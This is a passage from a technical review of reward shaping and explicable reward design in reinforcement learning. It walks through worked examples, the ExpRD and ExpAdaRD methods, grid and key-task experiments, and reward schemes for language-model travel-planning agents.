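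If the cut-off comes from the agent's lookahead, the designer should keep the final potential, because the 9.5 stands for reward that the agent will collect further down the corridor after its plan ends. If that potential were zero, the telescoping sum would restore the original gap of −1. Grześ likewise notes that planning needs a non-zero final potential, while learning from runs that stop needs a zero one.

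Equal gaps at every horizon therefore help an agent with a short lookahead but mislead one whose task ends early. It is easy to mistake a training run that stops only for the experimenter's convenience for a task that ends early. If a training run of the full corridor stops after three steps, the designer sets the final potential to zero, and the learner treats the stop as a real ending, the learner will learn to take the coin. The theorem still holds, because the original reward would have taught the same behavior, but that behavior is wrong for the task the designer had in mind.

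### Which guarantees cover safety and which cover speed

Potentials that depend on the time left are one case of dynamic shaping, in which the potential changes as the agent acts or learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to dynamic shaping in 2012. If Φ_k is the potential at step k, the added term must be γΦ_(k+1)(s′) − Φ_k(s) so that the terms cancel as before. This uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters.

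Bahrpeyma warns that this pairing breaks under a common shortcut, which is to fade out the guidance by multiplying the whole shaping term by a shrinking weight. If the bicycle moves forward while the weight is 1 and back after the weight has dropped to 0, it keeps the bonus of 3. The designer has to apply the weight to the potential itself, so that the bicycle loses the 3 as the weight falls.

Researchers have made this kind of mistake too. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning arbitrary advice into a changing potential, and claimed that this would preserve the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change the optimal policy, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit in their tests. Their replacement leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice to influence the choice of action directly, and this influence fades to zero.

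These theorems establish that shaping leaves the solution of the original task unchanged but, as Bahrpeyma points out, they don't establish that the agent learns any faster. Existing results on learning speed cover only particular constructions or simple settings. In experiments with neural networks, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably affected how well shaping worked, although it makes no difference in the idealised theory.

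Bahrpeyma's review classifies 21 dynamic shaping methods by their guarantees. Six are proven to preserve the optimum exactly, one of them only in a particular setting, and all six derive their shaping from the agent's accumulated experience. None of the methods that adjust the shaping according to measured task performance has such a proof. A designer choosing among the methods therefore gets either a proof that the optimum is preserved or a direct check on whether the shaping is helping. Bahrpeyma sees no theoretical obstacle to having both, and cautions that the pattern may reflect which papers the review included.

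Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why a safe potential can still slow learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects it after every step. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same corrections as one without shaping whose table starts out higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Under the usual rules for choosing actions, the two also behave identically. A fixed potential is therefore an initial guess at the values, and a bad guess slows learning. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search exponentially long, while values that are too high keep it polynomial if moves are deterministic.

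With V* as the potential and a table that would otherwise start at zero, the corridor learner begins with an estimate of 8.145 for both actions in the first cell. Walking leaves its estimate unchanged, but taking the coin lowers the coin's estimate towards 1, so the learner ranks the two actions correctly after trying the coin once.

### What designers use instead of V*

The difficulty is that a designer who has V* and knows the transition rule can already work out the best action in every state, and so has no need to train an agent. Devidze and colleagues assume a teacher who has solved the task and wants to help someone else learn it, such as a student in an educational game. Designers who haven't solved the task have to approximate V*.

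Even a poor approximation can work. If a potential is off by at most ε in any state, then by the formula for finite horizons, the shaped gap is off by at most 2γ^(h+1)ε. In the corridor, suppose the designer uses cV* as the potential. The gap of "take" for h = 0 to 3 is then 8.145c − 1, which is positive when c is above 0.123, so potentials an eighth of their true size are enough to make an agent that sees one step ahead walk past the coin.

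Guesses at the value of a state are often based on distance. Klassen describes experiments by Ng, Harada and Russell on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and tried both this estimate and half of it as the potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many flags it had and on a rough estimate of the length of the whole trip.

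The agent can also learn a potential during training. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, had the agent learn values for a simplified version of the state space and use them as potentials in the full one. Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) used the agent's current value estimates directly, and reported faster training across a standard set of Atari games. The estimates then help determine the rewards that train them. Bahrpeyma notes that the convergence proofs cover learners that store values in a table, but not those that use neural networks.

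A potential learned from experience helps little until the agent has received some reward. Devidze proves a related result for rewards that an agent designs for itself, which need not be potential-based. In the example, the agent starts on a line of states with 40 states to its left and the only reward at the right-hand end, 20 states away. A simple learner needs at least 2^19 steps on average (about 524,000) to find the optimal policy. Adding only the self-designed reward leaves this lower bound unchanged, because the agent has no successes to learn from. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states reduces the figure to 1,240 steps, and combining the bonus with the self-designed reward reduces it to at most 62.

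## The 2021 explicable reward design method and its multi-horizon score

Shaping with V* gives the right gap at every horizon, but it puts non-zero rewards almost everywhere in the task. Devidze and colleagues asked how much of this benefit remains when only a few states may have non-zero rewards. In their method, ExpRD (for "explicable reward design"), a teacher who has already solved the task limits the number of states with non-zero rewards, then makes the new reward as informative as that limit and the invariance requirement allow.

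The cap is a proxy for ease of understanding. It also helps an engineer check for reward poisoning, an attack that alters rewards so that an agent learns the attacker's policy. Devidze tested the method only on software learners and left studies with people to future work, so its value for human learners is still a conjecture.

### The score

ExpRD measures informativeness by adding up one term for every combination of target policy, horizon, state and wrong action:

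I(R) = Σ_π Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a ℓ(δ_h(s,a))

Here π runs over the target policies, which the teacher picks from the policies that are optimal under the original reward. The horizon h runs over a list H, which the teacher also chooses. The state s runs over all states, and the action a runs over the actions that are not optimal in s under the original reward. The function ℓ turns a gap into points. It must never decrease as the gap grows, and it must be concave, so each further increase of the same size adds no more points than the one before.

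The main choice for ℓ is the negated hinge loss:

ℓ(δ_h(s,a)) = −max(0, δ*(s,a) − δ_h(s,a))

The score compares the new reward's gap at horizon h with δ*(s,a), the infinite-horizon gap under the original reward. A gap smaller than δ* lowers the score by the difference, and a larger one leaves it unchanged, so the highest possible score is 0, which the V*-shaped reward attains.

In the corridor, only the first cell offers a choice, and the only wrong action there is to take the coin, for which δ* = 7.145. Let the list of horizons be {1, 4}. Under the original reward, the gap is −1 at h = 1, which is 8.145 short of δ*, and 7.145 at h = 4, which equals δ*. The original reward therefore scores −8.145, and the V*-shaped one scores 0. These scores are hard to interpret without the list of horizons, because the original reward would also score 0 with {4} and would score −32.58 with {0, 1, 2, 3}.

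Every horizon on the list has the same weight. If the teacher adds 8, 16 and 32 to {1, 4}, the corridor's original reward still scores −8.145 in total because it passes at all three added horizons. But its average per horizon improves from −4.07 to −1.63, although an agent that counts two rewards will still take the coin. A teacher who cares most about short-sighted learners can express this only through the choice of horizons.

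The hinge loss also penalizes a gap only by how far it falls short, with no extra penalty for having the wrong sign. For example, two rewards for the corridor can both score −8.145 over the horizons {0, 1} and both have the correct gap of 7.145 in the long run. The first gives 1 for the coin and 8.574 for the second walk, so the gap is −1 at h = 0 and 7.145 at h = 1. The second gives −3.07 for the coin and 5 for the last walk, so the gap is 3.07 at both horizons. An agent that counts only the immediate reward takes the coin under the first reward but walks under the second.

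### Why a solver can find the best reward

Once the teacher has fixed the target policy, every gap is a weighted sum of rewards. In the corridor, for example, the gap of "take" at h = 4 is

R(1,walk) + 0.95 R(2,walk) + 0.9025 R(3,walk) + 0.857 R(4,walk) + 0.815 R(5,walk) − R(1,take)

where the numbers in brackets are cells. At h = 1 the sum stops after the second term and then subtracts R(1,take). In a task with chance, each weight is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take that action in that state by step h, if it starts with the target action, minus the same number if it starts with a. The weights depend on the transition rule, the target policy and h, but not on the rewards, so the gap is linear in R. This would fail if the agent chose its best follow-up after the first step, because that choice would itself depend on the rewards.

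Each term in the score applies a concave function to a linear function of R, so each term is concave in R, and so is their sum. Every local maximum of the score is therefore a global maximum, and a standard solver that keeps climbing will reach the best value.

The solver works under several constraints. The reward must be zero outside the goal states and a chosen set Z of extra states, and no reward may exceed R_max in absolute value. (The method assumes an original reward that is non-zero only in certain goal states. In the corridor these are the first cell, with the coin, and the last.) Two further conditions enforce invariance for each target policy π:

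C.1: Q_∞(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q_∞(s′,π(s′))]

C.2: Q_∞(s,π(s)) ≥ Q_∞(s,a) + δ*(s), for every a that is not optimal in s under the original reward

C.1 requires Q_∞ to be the true infinite-horizon value of the target policy under the new reward. C.2 requires the target action's value to exceed that of every wrong action by at least δ*(s), the smallest such gap in that state under the original reward. All of these conditions are linear in R. The original reward satisfies them, so a solution always exists, and the best solution never scores below the original reward.

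C.2 requires more than invariance. Raising the reward for the corridor's coin from 1 to 8 would leave walking optimal but reduce its lead to 0.145, below the 7.145 that C.2 requires. The extra margin protects a learner whose estimates contain errors.

ExpRD assumes that the original reward specifies the right behaviour and is merely hard to learn from. Under C.2, the teacher must choose a target policy that is optimal under the original reward. In the loop at γ = 0.95, the only such policy is to tick forever, so ExpRD would help the agent learn to do that sooner, even if the designer wants the job finished.

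### Two gaps in the invariance conditions

Devidze and colleagues state that C.1 and C.2 guarantee invariance even if the teacher targets only some of the optimal policies. This isn't quite true when actions are tied. Suppose an agent next to a goal can enter it for a reward of 10, which ends the run, or step back into a waiting room for a reward of 0. The room has a left and a right door, and both lead back to where the agent was. The doors are equally good, so neither is a wrong action and C.2 constrains neither. If the only target policy uses the left door, a reward of 2 for the right door satisfies every condition and leaves the score unchanged. But the agent's best plan is then to circle through the right door forever, which is worth 19.5 at γ = 0.95, instead of entering the goal for 10.

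Including the policy that uses the right door among the targets would rule out this reward. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) is a successor that also takes the learner's current policy into account. Under its conditions, every action, including tied ones, must be worse than the target action by at least its original gap, so one target policy is enough. The 2021 experiments used a single target policy with the older conditions, but Devidze checked the resulting rewards in the grid experiment below and found no policy that was optimal under them but suboptimal under the original reward.

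The other gap matters more for a learner with a short horizon. C.1 and C.2 concern only infinite-horizon values. Finite horizons affect only the score, so a bad result at one horizon lowers the score but is never forbidden. The corridor's original reward satisfies both conditions even though its gap at h = 1 is −1. If the cap on rewarded states is tight, the solver may leave such gaps in place and improve the score elsewhere. A teacher who needs the right action at a particular horizon could add the constraint δ_h(s,a) ≥ 0. Since the gap is linear in R, the problem would remain as easy to solve, but the original reward might no longer satisfy the constraints, and a solution might not exist within the cap. ExpRD doesn't include this constraint.

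### Sparse or informative

The corridor is too simple to show the harm a sparse reward does, because four of its cells offer no choice. Suppose instead that there is no coin, that the agent can quit for a reward of 0 in any of the five cells, and that walking from the fifth cell still gives 10. Quitting should be worse than walking by 8.145 in the first cell, 8.574 in the second, 9.025 in the third, 9.5 in the fourth and 10 in the fifth. An agent that counts two rewards (h = 1) reaches the 10 within its horizon only from the last two cells. In the other three, its gap between walking and quitting is 0, and with H = {1} the original reward scores −25.74.

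Suppose the teacher, with R_max = 10, also gives a reward of 10 for walking in the third cell. This raises the gaps in the second and third cells to the required size. Only the first cell's gap is still too small, and the score rises to −8.145. Another reward in the first cell brings the score to 0. The shortest horizon on the list therefore determines how sparse a reward with a perfect score can be. An agent that counts two rewards needs a reward in every second cell, or three of the five, while an agent that counts only one needs a reward in all five.

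In a larger task the teacher has to decide which states deserve a reward. Trying every set is slow. With 49 states, one of them the goal, there are about 1.7 million ways to choose five others. ExpRD uses a greedy search instead:

1. Start with rewards in the goal states only.
2. For each unused state, solve the concave problem with that state added.
3. Keep the state that raises the score most.
4. Repeat until the set holds B extra states.

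For B = 5 this takes 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 + 44 = 230 runs of the solver. In the corridor with quitting, the search picks the third cell first, which gains 17.6 points, compared with 16.7 for the second cell. The teacher can also add a bonus, weighted by λ, for states that seem important, such as doorways. At λ = 0 the search uses only the score. As λ grows without limit, the search picks states by the bonus alone, and the solver only sets the rewards.

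### What the greedy guarantee assumes

Greedy search works well when extra states have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. ExpRD's score may not have this property, because two states may be useful only together, and a search that adds one state at a time can then miss both. In *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016) showed that a weaker property is enough for greedy search to come within a constant factor of the best set. It requires the gains from adding each item separately to total at least a fixed fraction of the gain from adding them all together.

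Devidze and colleagues adapted this result to rewards that must also satisfy C.1 and C.2. They subtract a small penalty on large rewards from the score, and measure the improvement f over the best reward that uses only goal states. They then prove that

f_greedy ≥ (1 − e^(−c)) f_best, with c = κ (m/M) · d_non² / (d_opt² + d_non²)

The constants m and M are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the penalised score. The constants d_opt and d_non limit its slope, which is how fast it changes when the teacher adjusts rewards slightly. The slope must be at most d_opt for the states already in use and at least d_non for each unused state. The constant κ is at most 1 and measures how far the teacher can move the reward in an unused state before breaking a constraint.

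The guarantee is weak in practice. Since c is always below 1, it never exceeds 63% of the best improvement. If m is a tenth of M, the two slopes are equal, and κ = 1, then c is 0.05 and the guarantee falls to about 5%. If adding a small reward to any unused state would leave the score unchanged, d_non is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The negated hinge loss also fits the theorem poorly, because its slope jumps where the shortfall reaches zero, and no finite M allows for such a jump. The proof suits smoother choices of ℓ, so for the hinge loss, evidence that greedy search finds good states has to come from experiments.

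### Four rooms

The first experiment used a grid of 49 cells, divided by walls into four rooms. The agent could move up, left, down or right, but with probability 0.1 it made a different move from the one it chose. Moving right from the top-right corner gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. No other move gave a reward, though some moves out of the bottom-left corner also ended the episode. The discount factor was 0.95 and the list of horizons was {1, 4, 8, 16, 32}. The agent trained on the new reward using Q-learning, in episodes of at most 50 steps. Devidze and colleagues evaluated it on the original reward and averaged the results over 40 runs.

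For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand, as a designer might. They picked five subgoals by giving high scores to the four "gates" between rooms and lower scores to the centres of the rooms. In each of the five cells, an optimal move earned 1 and other moves earned −1. They also tried ExpRD with the same five cells, and used the optimal values of the handmade reward as a potential for shaping the original reward.

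The appendix of Devidze's thesis gives the number of episodes until the learner reached 25%, 75% and 95% of the total expected reward:

| Reward | Cells with a non-zero reward | Score | Episodes to 25% | To 75% | To 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.1557 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made, five subgoals | 6 | −0.1122 | 1,010 | never | never |
| ExpRD, same five subgoals | 6 | −0.1070 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
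| ExpRD, three cells of its choice | 4 | −0.0842 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, five cells of its choice | 6 | −0.0709 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| ExpRD, no limit on cells | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaped with values of the hand-made reward | 49 | −0.0797 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Shaped with V* | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

Most of the reduction in training episodes comes from the first few extra cells. Three of them cut the episodes needed for 95% from 20,570 to 1,514, and two more cut them to 822, a 25-fold improvement on the original reward. Removing the limit reduces the number by another factor of nine. The greedy search picked gates even though nothing marked them as important. These counts exclude the teacher's computation, which begins with solving the task.

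The hand-made reward produced a suboptimal policy, even though it rewarded only optimal moves and punished the others. The cause is probably the same as for the bicycle in the previous section. An agent that repeatedly steps through a gate and back earns 1 on every second step. Without random slips, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²), or 10.3, while reaching the goal is worth at most 10, and less from a distance. In at least one cell, a policy that is optimal under the hand-made reward makes a move that lowers the original return by 4.84.

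ExpRD avoided this fault with the same five cells, so its constraints were what prevented it. The designer could hardly have detected the fault from the score alone, since the two rewards score nearly the same (−0.1122 and −0.1070). But with ExpRD's reward for these cells, the learner was slow to get from 75% to 95%, and the reward cut the original's 20,570 episodes by less than a third. When ExpRD chose the five cells itself, the learner needed 822 episodes. Choosing subgoals by intuition was therefore a poor substitute for the search, even in a grid where the doorways look like the obvious choice.

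The hand-made reward worked far better when used for shaping than when used directly. Shaping preserved the optimal policies, and the learner reached 95% in 146 episodes. It also beat ExpRD's reward, which used five chosen cells, but it put non-zero rewards in all 49. If nobody needs to read the reward, turning a rough guess into a potential is the better option here, and it doesn't require solving the original task.

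Apart from the hand-made reward, a better score nearly always went with faster learning to 95%. The exception is the pair just compared, where the shaped reward has the lower score but learns more than five times as fast. The score is also the same for the two rewards that reach 0, although one needs 90 episodes and the other 15. Many different rewards can reach this maximum, and the hinge loss doesn't raise the score any further. With no limit on cells, ExpRD made the target action lead every wrong action by at least 1.51 in the long run. Under V*-shaping the smallest lead was 0.0009, the same as under the original reward. ExpRD's larger minimum lead did not make learning faster.

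### Other horizons and loss functions

The scores in the table come from a variant of the formula that averages over horizons and states and measures each shortfall from δ*(s), the smallest gap in the state. It takes the maximum of the wrong actions' hinge terms instead of their sum, so as printed it counts only the wrong action with the smallest shortfall. A state can then get a perfect score while two other wrong actions still look attractive, which may be one reason rewards with a perfect score differ in speed. The concavity proof doesn't cover this variant either, because the maximum of concave functions need not be concave.

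Devidze therefore also tried the plain sum, with δ*(s) and with δ*(s,a) as the reference value, and the maximum with δ*(s,a). Two further versions replaced the hinge loss, one with a linear function, which lets a surplus at one horizon make up for a shortfall at another, and the other with a negated exponential, which penalizes large shortfalls much more heavily than small ones. Devidze concluded from the learning curves that ExpRD's rewards were effective in this grid under all six versions.

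Besides {1, 4, 8, 16, 32}, Devidze tried every horizon from 1 to 20, where 20 is the soft horizon 1/(1−γ), and every horizon from 10 to 20. All three lists again gave effective rewards that sped up learning. The last list has no short horizons. Even at horizon 10, an agent counts 11 rewards, which is enough to reach the goal from 46 of the 49 cells if no wall forces a detour and no move goes astray. This result therefore casts doubt on the idea that short horizons make the rewards effective.

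Each of the three lists contains at least five horizons, so these tests don't show whether summing over horizons works better than using one well-chosen horizon. The grid is also too small to show what happens when every listed horizon is too short to reach the goal from most states, as would be the case if the goal were hundreds of steps away.

### A line with a key

The second experiment used a task with too many states to list. The agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It must pick up a key somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, go to the stretch between 0.9 and 1, and then move right to earn a reward of 10. Each move covers about 0.075, varying slightly at random, and the agent takes a random action with probability 0.1.

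Devidze and colleagues divided the line into 20 segments and recorded whether the agent has the key, which gives 40 abstract states. They averaged the transitions and rewards within each segment, ran ExpRD on the simplified task, and gave every point on the line the reward of its segment. The learner used a finer division with 200 states.

A theorem in the thesis limits how much this simplification can cost. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between two points that share a segment, and ε_T the largest difference in where the same action leads from them, measured as the sum of the differences in probability over all segments. Under a further condition on the averaging, any policy that is optimal under the designed reward loses at most

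2ε_R/(1−γ)² + γ ε_T R_max/(2(1−γ)³)

With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 10, the bound is 800 ε_R + 38,000 ε_T. No policy can earn more than 10 in this task, so the bound is informative only if ε_T is below about 0.0003. On the line, ε_T is far larger, so the bound gives no assurance for this experiment. For example, an agent that moves right from 0 lands in the second segment, while one that moves right from 0.04, in the same segment as 0, lands in the third.

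The learner failed to learn the task under the original reward. It succeeded with ExpRD's reward, both when that reward was limited to five abstract states besides the goal and when the number of states was unlimited. It also succeeded with a shaped reward based on the simplified task's values. The five-state reward included a large reward for picking up the key. The agent never loses the key, so it can't earn this reward repeatedly, as it could with a reward for passing through a gate between rooms. A person reading the reward function could work out that the agent needs to get the key first.

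Devidze repeated the test with 400 states and found similar results. In a third version, a small neural network chose actions from the agent's exact position and learned by REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. The designed rewards again helped where the original reward failed, though slightly less than before. Devidze notes that the invariance guarantee may not hold for such a learner. C.1 and C.2 ensure that the best policy is the right one, but a network that adjusts many states at once may be unable to represent that policy, or may learn a different one.

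Larger tasks would also be harder for the solver, because the number of constraints grows with the product of the numbers of states, actions, target policies and horizons. Each horizon the teacher adds means more computation in every one of the solver's many runs. Devidze and colleagues planned to look for a formulation that does not list every constraint explicitly.

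## Scoring a reward against the learner's current policy

ExpRD's score depends on the task, the target policy and the teacher's list of horizons, but not on what the learner can already do. In the corridor with quitting, for an agent that counts two rewards, ExpRD puts its first extra reward in the third cell. Suppose the learner already walks on from every cell except the first, where it still quits half the time. From the first cell, a reward in the third comes one step too late to count, so it doesn't help the learner correct that choice. A reward in the first cell would help, but ExpRD's score ranks that cell last of the four that have no reward yet.

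The same problem arises in training language models. There, a reward model, which is itself a trained network, scores the language model's outputs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that learning is slow when the outputs a model is likely to produce all get similar scores. The minimum time to improve by a fixed amount grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises the minimum tenfold. Even a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can teach slowly for this reason. A reward model that separates one language model's likely outputs may fail to separate another's, so the best choice of reward model depends on the learner. (The proof of this last point assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable parameter for each output.)

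### Choosing the reward for the next update

In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze and colleagues let the teacher redesign the reward as the learner improves. Their method, ExpAdaRD (for "explicable and adaptive reward design"), solves a two-level problem. At the inner level, the learner updates its current policy once using a reward R. At the outer level, the teacher looks for the R that produces the best updated policy, as measured by the original reward.

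The measure of "best" is built from the original infinite-horizon gaps δ\*(s,a). If p(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and d_π(s) is how often the target policy visits s, the learner's performance is

J = −Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a p(a|s) δ\*(s,a)

When the target policy is optimal, J is at most 0. It equals 0 when the learner makes no mistakes in the states the target policy visits, even if the learner makes mistakes in other states.

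Solving this directly would mean running the learning algorithm on every candidate reward. Devidze and colleagues avoid that by working out the update for one simple learner. It keeps a number θ(s,a) for each action in each state, turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax (so that a higher number means a more likely action), and takes a single policy-gradient step of size α. The argument multiplies two rates:

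1. Under reward R, the update changes θ(s,a) by α d_L(s) p(a|s) [Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s)]. Here d_L(s) is how often the learner visits s, Q_h is the h-step action value under R when the learner carries on with its own policy, and V_h is the average of Q_h over the learner's actions.
2. A small rise in θ(s,a) changes J at the rate d_π(s) p(a|s) [δ̄(s) − δ\*(s,a)], where δ̄(s) is the learner's average gap in s. Making an action more likely improves J if the action is better than the learner's average.

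The second rate should really be taken at the new policy, but the derivation uses the old one, which is accurate enough if the update is small. Multiplying the two, summing over states and actions, and dropping α gives the criterion:

I_h(R) = Σ_s d_π(s) d_L(s) Σ_a p(a|s)² [δ̄(s) − δ\*(s,a)] [Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s)]

The teacher can compute this without knowing the learner's actual algorithm, though it still needs the learner's current policy.

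### What each term does

The first two factors restrict the score to states that both the target policy and the learner visit. The next bracket is the teacher's rating of an action, which is positive if the action is better than the learner's average and negative if it is worse. The last bracket measures how attractive the new reward makes that action to the learner. The score is high when the new reward makes actions the teacher rates positively more attractive and those the teacher rates negatively less attractive.

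The effect of p(a|s)² is easiest to see in a state with two actions. Let p be the probability of the target action, δ\* the original gap of the other action, and g_h the target action's lead under the new reward after h steps. The state then contributes

2 d_π d_L p²(1−p)² δ\* g_h

The factor p²(1−p)² is 0.0625 when the learner chooses at random and 0.0023 when it is right 95% of the time, so a state loses nearly all its weight as the learner masters it. If the learner in the corridor above walks with probability 0.5 in the first cell and 0.99 in the others, then at h = 0 a reward for walking in the first cell adds more than a thousand times as much to the score as an equal reward in the third.

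The factor is also 0.0023 when the learner is wrong 95% of the time. A softmax learner barely changes its policy when it is nearly certain, whether or not it is right. The criterion predicts only the next update, so a teacher who follows it will put little effort into correcting a firmly held mistake, even if that correction matters most in the long run.

The horizon h affects only the new reward's side of the formula, since the teacher's judgement always uses the full original return. The formula also measures something slightly different from the gaps in earlier sections, because the learner follows its own policy after the first action, not the target policy. A distant reward therefore becomes more useful as the learner improves. In the first cell at h = 4, the prize at the end of the corridor gives walking a lead of 0.51 if the learner quits half the time in every cell, compared with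 8.145 if it always walks on.

In practice, Devidze and colleagues use only the immediate reward (h = 0 in the count used here, although they label it h = 1). They argue that a short horizon produces stronger signals and saves computation. They also suggest summing the criterion over several horizons, as ExpRD does, when the teacher serves different kinds of learners, but they did not test this.

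At h = 0 the score can't detect a reward that the agent could collect repeatedly, like the one that sent the bicycle round in circles, so the invariance conditions have to exclude such rewards. The reward also needs a cap on its size because, unlike ExpRD's hinge loss, I_h has no maximum, and doubling every reward doubles the score.

### The convergence theorem

Devidze and colleagues prove that a learner trained this way reaches the target behaviour in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. For the proof, they drop the invariance and interpretability constraints and keep only the cap R_max. They assume that the teacher knows an optimal policy and that in every round the learner switches, in all states at once, to the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random.

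Suppose a state has three actions with original gaps of 0, 1 and 10. A learner that chooses at random has an average gap of 3.67. The teacher gives R_max to the first two actions, whose gaps are below this average, and −R_max to the third, so the learner drops the third. The average is now 0.5, so the learner drops the second action in the next round. In the worst case, the learner drops only one action per round.

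The proof needs a small repair. Once the learner has dropped an action, p(a|s) is zero and the action's reward no longer affects the score. The formula in the proof then sets that reward back to R_max. In the example, the learner resumes the third action as it drops the second, resumes the second a round later, and never settles on the first alone. The argument works if the teacher keeps the penalty on every action the learner has dropped.

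Even the repaired theorem is not evidence that adapting the reward speeds up learning. This learner looks only at immediate rewards, so a fixed reward of R_max for the target action and −R_max for all others would teach it the target policy in one round. Shaping with V\* would do the same. Adapting the reward can help only when constraints rule out such fixed rewards, as they do in the experiments.

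### Two navigation tasks

The first experiment used the four-room grid from the ExpRD study, with a 5% chance of a wrong move and at most 30 steps per episode. To keep the reward readable, Devidze and colleagues divided the grid into nine blocks plus the goal cell and gave all cells in a block the same four rewards, one for each direction. The second experiment used the key task from the same study, but with a chain of separate states instead of the continuous line. A small decision tree sorted the states into five groups, each with its own reward for moving left, moving right and picking up.

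The learner used REINFORCE with a table. Devidze and colleagues compared four rewards:

- the original reward
- a reward that met the invariance and structural constraints but maximised no score
- ExpRD's fixed reward
- ExpAdaRD's reward, recomputed every five episodes while the learner updated its policy every two

They tried each with a single learner that began by acting at random, and with a mixed group with five different starting policies. The mixed learners chose a wrong move with probability 0.5 at the gates between rooms in the grid, and a wrong action with probability 0.7 in various states on the chain. The results are averages over 40 runs in the grid and 30 on the chain.

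ExpAdaRD's learners converged fastest in both tasks. In the grid, their lead was larger with the mixed group, as one would expect if a fixed reward suits some starting policies better than others. Devidze and colleagues present these results as learning curves without a table of scores, so the speed-up is hard to quantify.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward, because ExpAdaRD and ExpRD use different criteria and none of the baselines computes ExpAdaRD's reward once and then freezes it. Some of the gain may come from larger rewards, since ExpAdaRD's rewards quickly grew to a high magnitude. Recomputing the reward every 100 or 1,000 episodes made the results less variable without changing overall performance, so the teacher doesn't have to follow the learner closely. Updating less often also takes much less computation, because each new reward requires solving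 another optimisation problem.

### When changing the training conditions pays

Teachers can also adapt the task instead of the reward, by starting with easier versions. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed when such a curriculum helps. In their model, the learner takes one action per episode, choosing a number that should be close to a target. A dense reward falls steadily with distance from the target. A sparse reward is close to zero except in a narrow range around the target.

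Learning time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance under the dense reward, but roughly exponentially with the square of that distance under the sparse reward. A curriculum makes little difference with the dense reward. In the simplest version of the model, starting five bump-widths away instead of three makes learning take about 700 times as long with a sparse reward, but only 15% longer with a dense one if the learner has to get within a tenth of a width. When actions also cost effort, a learner that seldom hits the target can end up doing nothing.

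Vastola and colleagues vary the task's difficulty and the amount of exploration, but keep the width of the bump fixed because widening it has the same effect as exploring more. By this account, a teacher should make the reward denser for learners that rarely earn it, but gains little by doing so for other learners.

### Language-model agents that plan trips

Researchers have tried this with language models on the TravelPlanner benchmark. The agent gets a trip request, looks up flights, hotels and restaurants with search tools, and submits an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds if it meets every commonsense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and every user requirement, such as a budget.

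Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, introduced a reward for this task that starts dense and becomes sparse during training. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared it with three fixed rewards:

- Dense: the share of commonsense rules met, the share of user requirements met, one point for meeting all of the former, one for all of the latter, and one for overall success.
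- Semi-sparse: only the last three points.
- Success-only: only the last point.
- Dense-to-sparse: the dense reward for two passes through the training data, the semi-sparse one for two, and success-only for the last.

Neither study computed h-step gaps. All four rewards arrive only when the agent submits its itinerary, so every gap is zero at any horizon that ends before then. "Dense" here means partial credit for an imperfect plan, not earlier feedback.

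Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 synthetic requests. These are the success rates on 1,000 test requests, in per cent:

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
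| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Success-only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Dense-to-sparse | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from a staged reward and larger models do better with a dense one. The evidence for the benefit to small models is thin. The staged reward leads by 1.1 points at 1.5B and 1.7 at 3B, about what chance differences on 1,000 test requests could produce. The table also doesn't include the spread across repeated training runs. At 7B, the staged reward came last, 5.8 points behind the dense one, which is harder to attribute to chance in the test.

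Zhu and colleagues ran each setting five times, on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and found no significant benefit from staging:

| Reward | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| Semi-sparse | 13.3 | 44.1 |
| Success-only | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| Dense-to-sparse | 27.1 | 47.0 |

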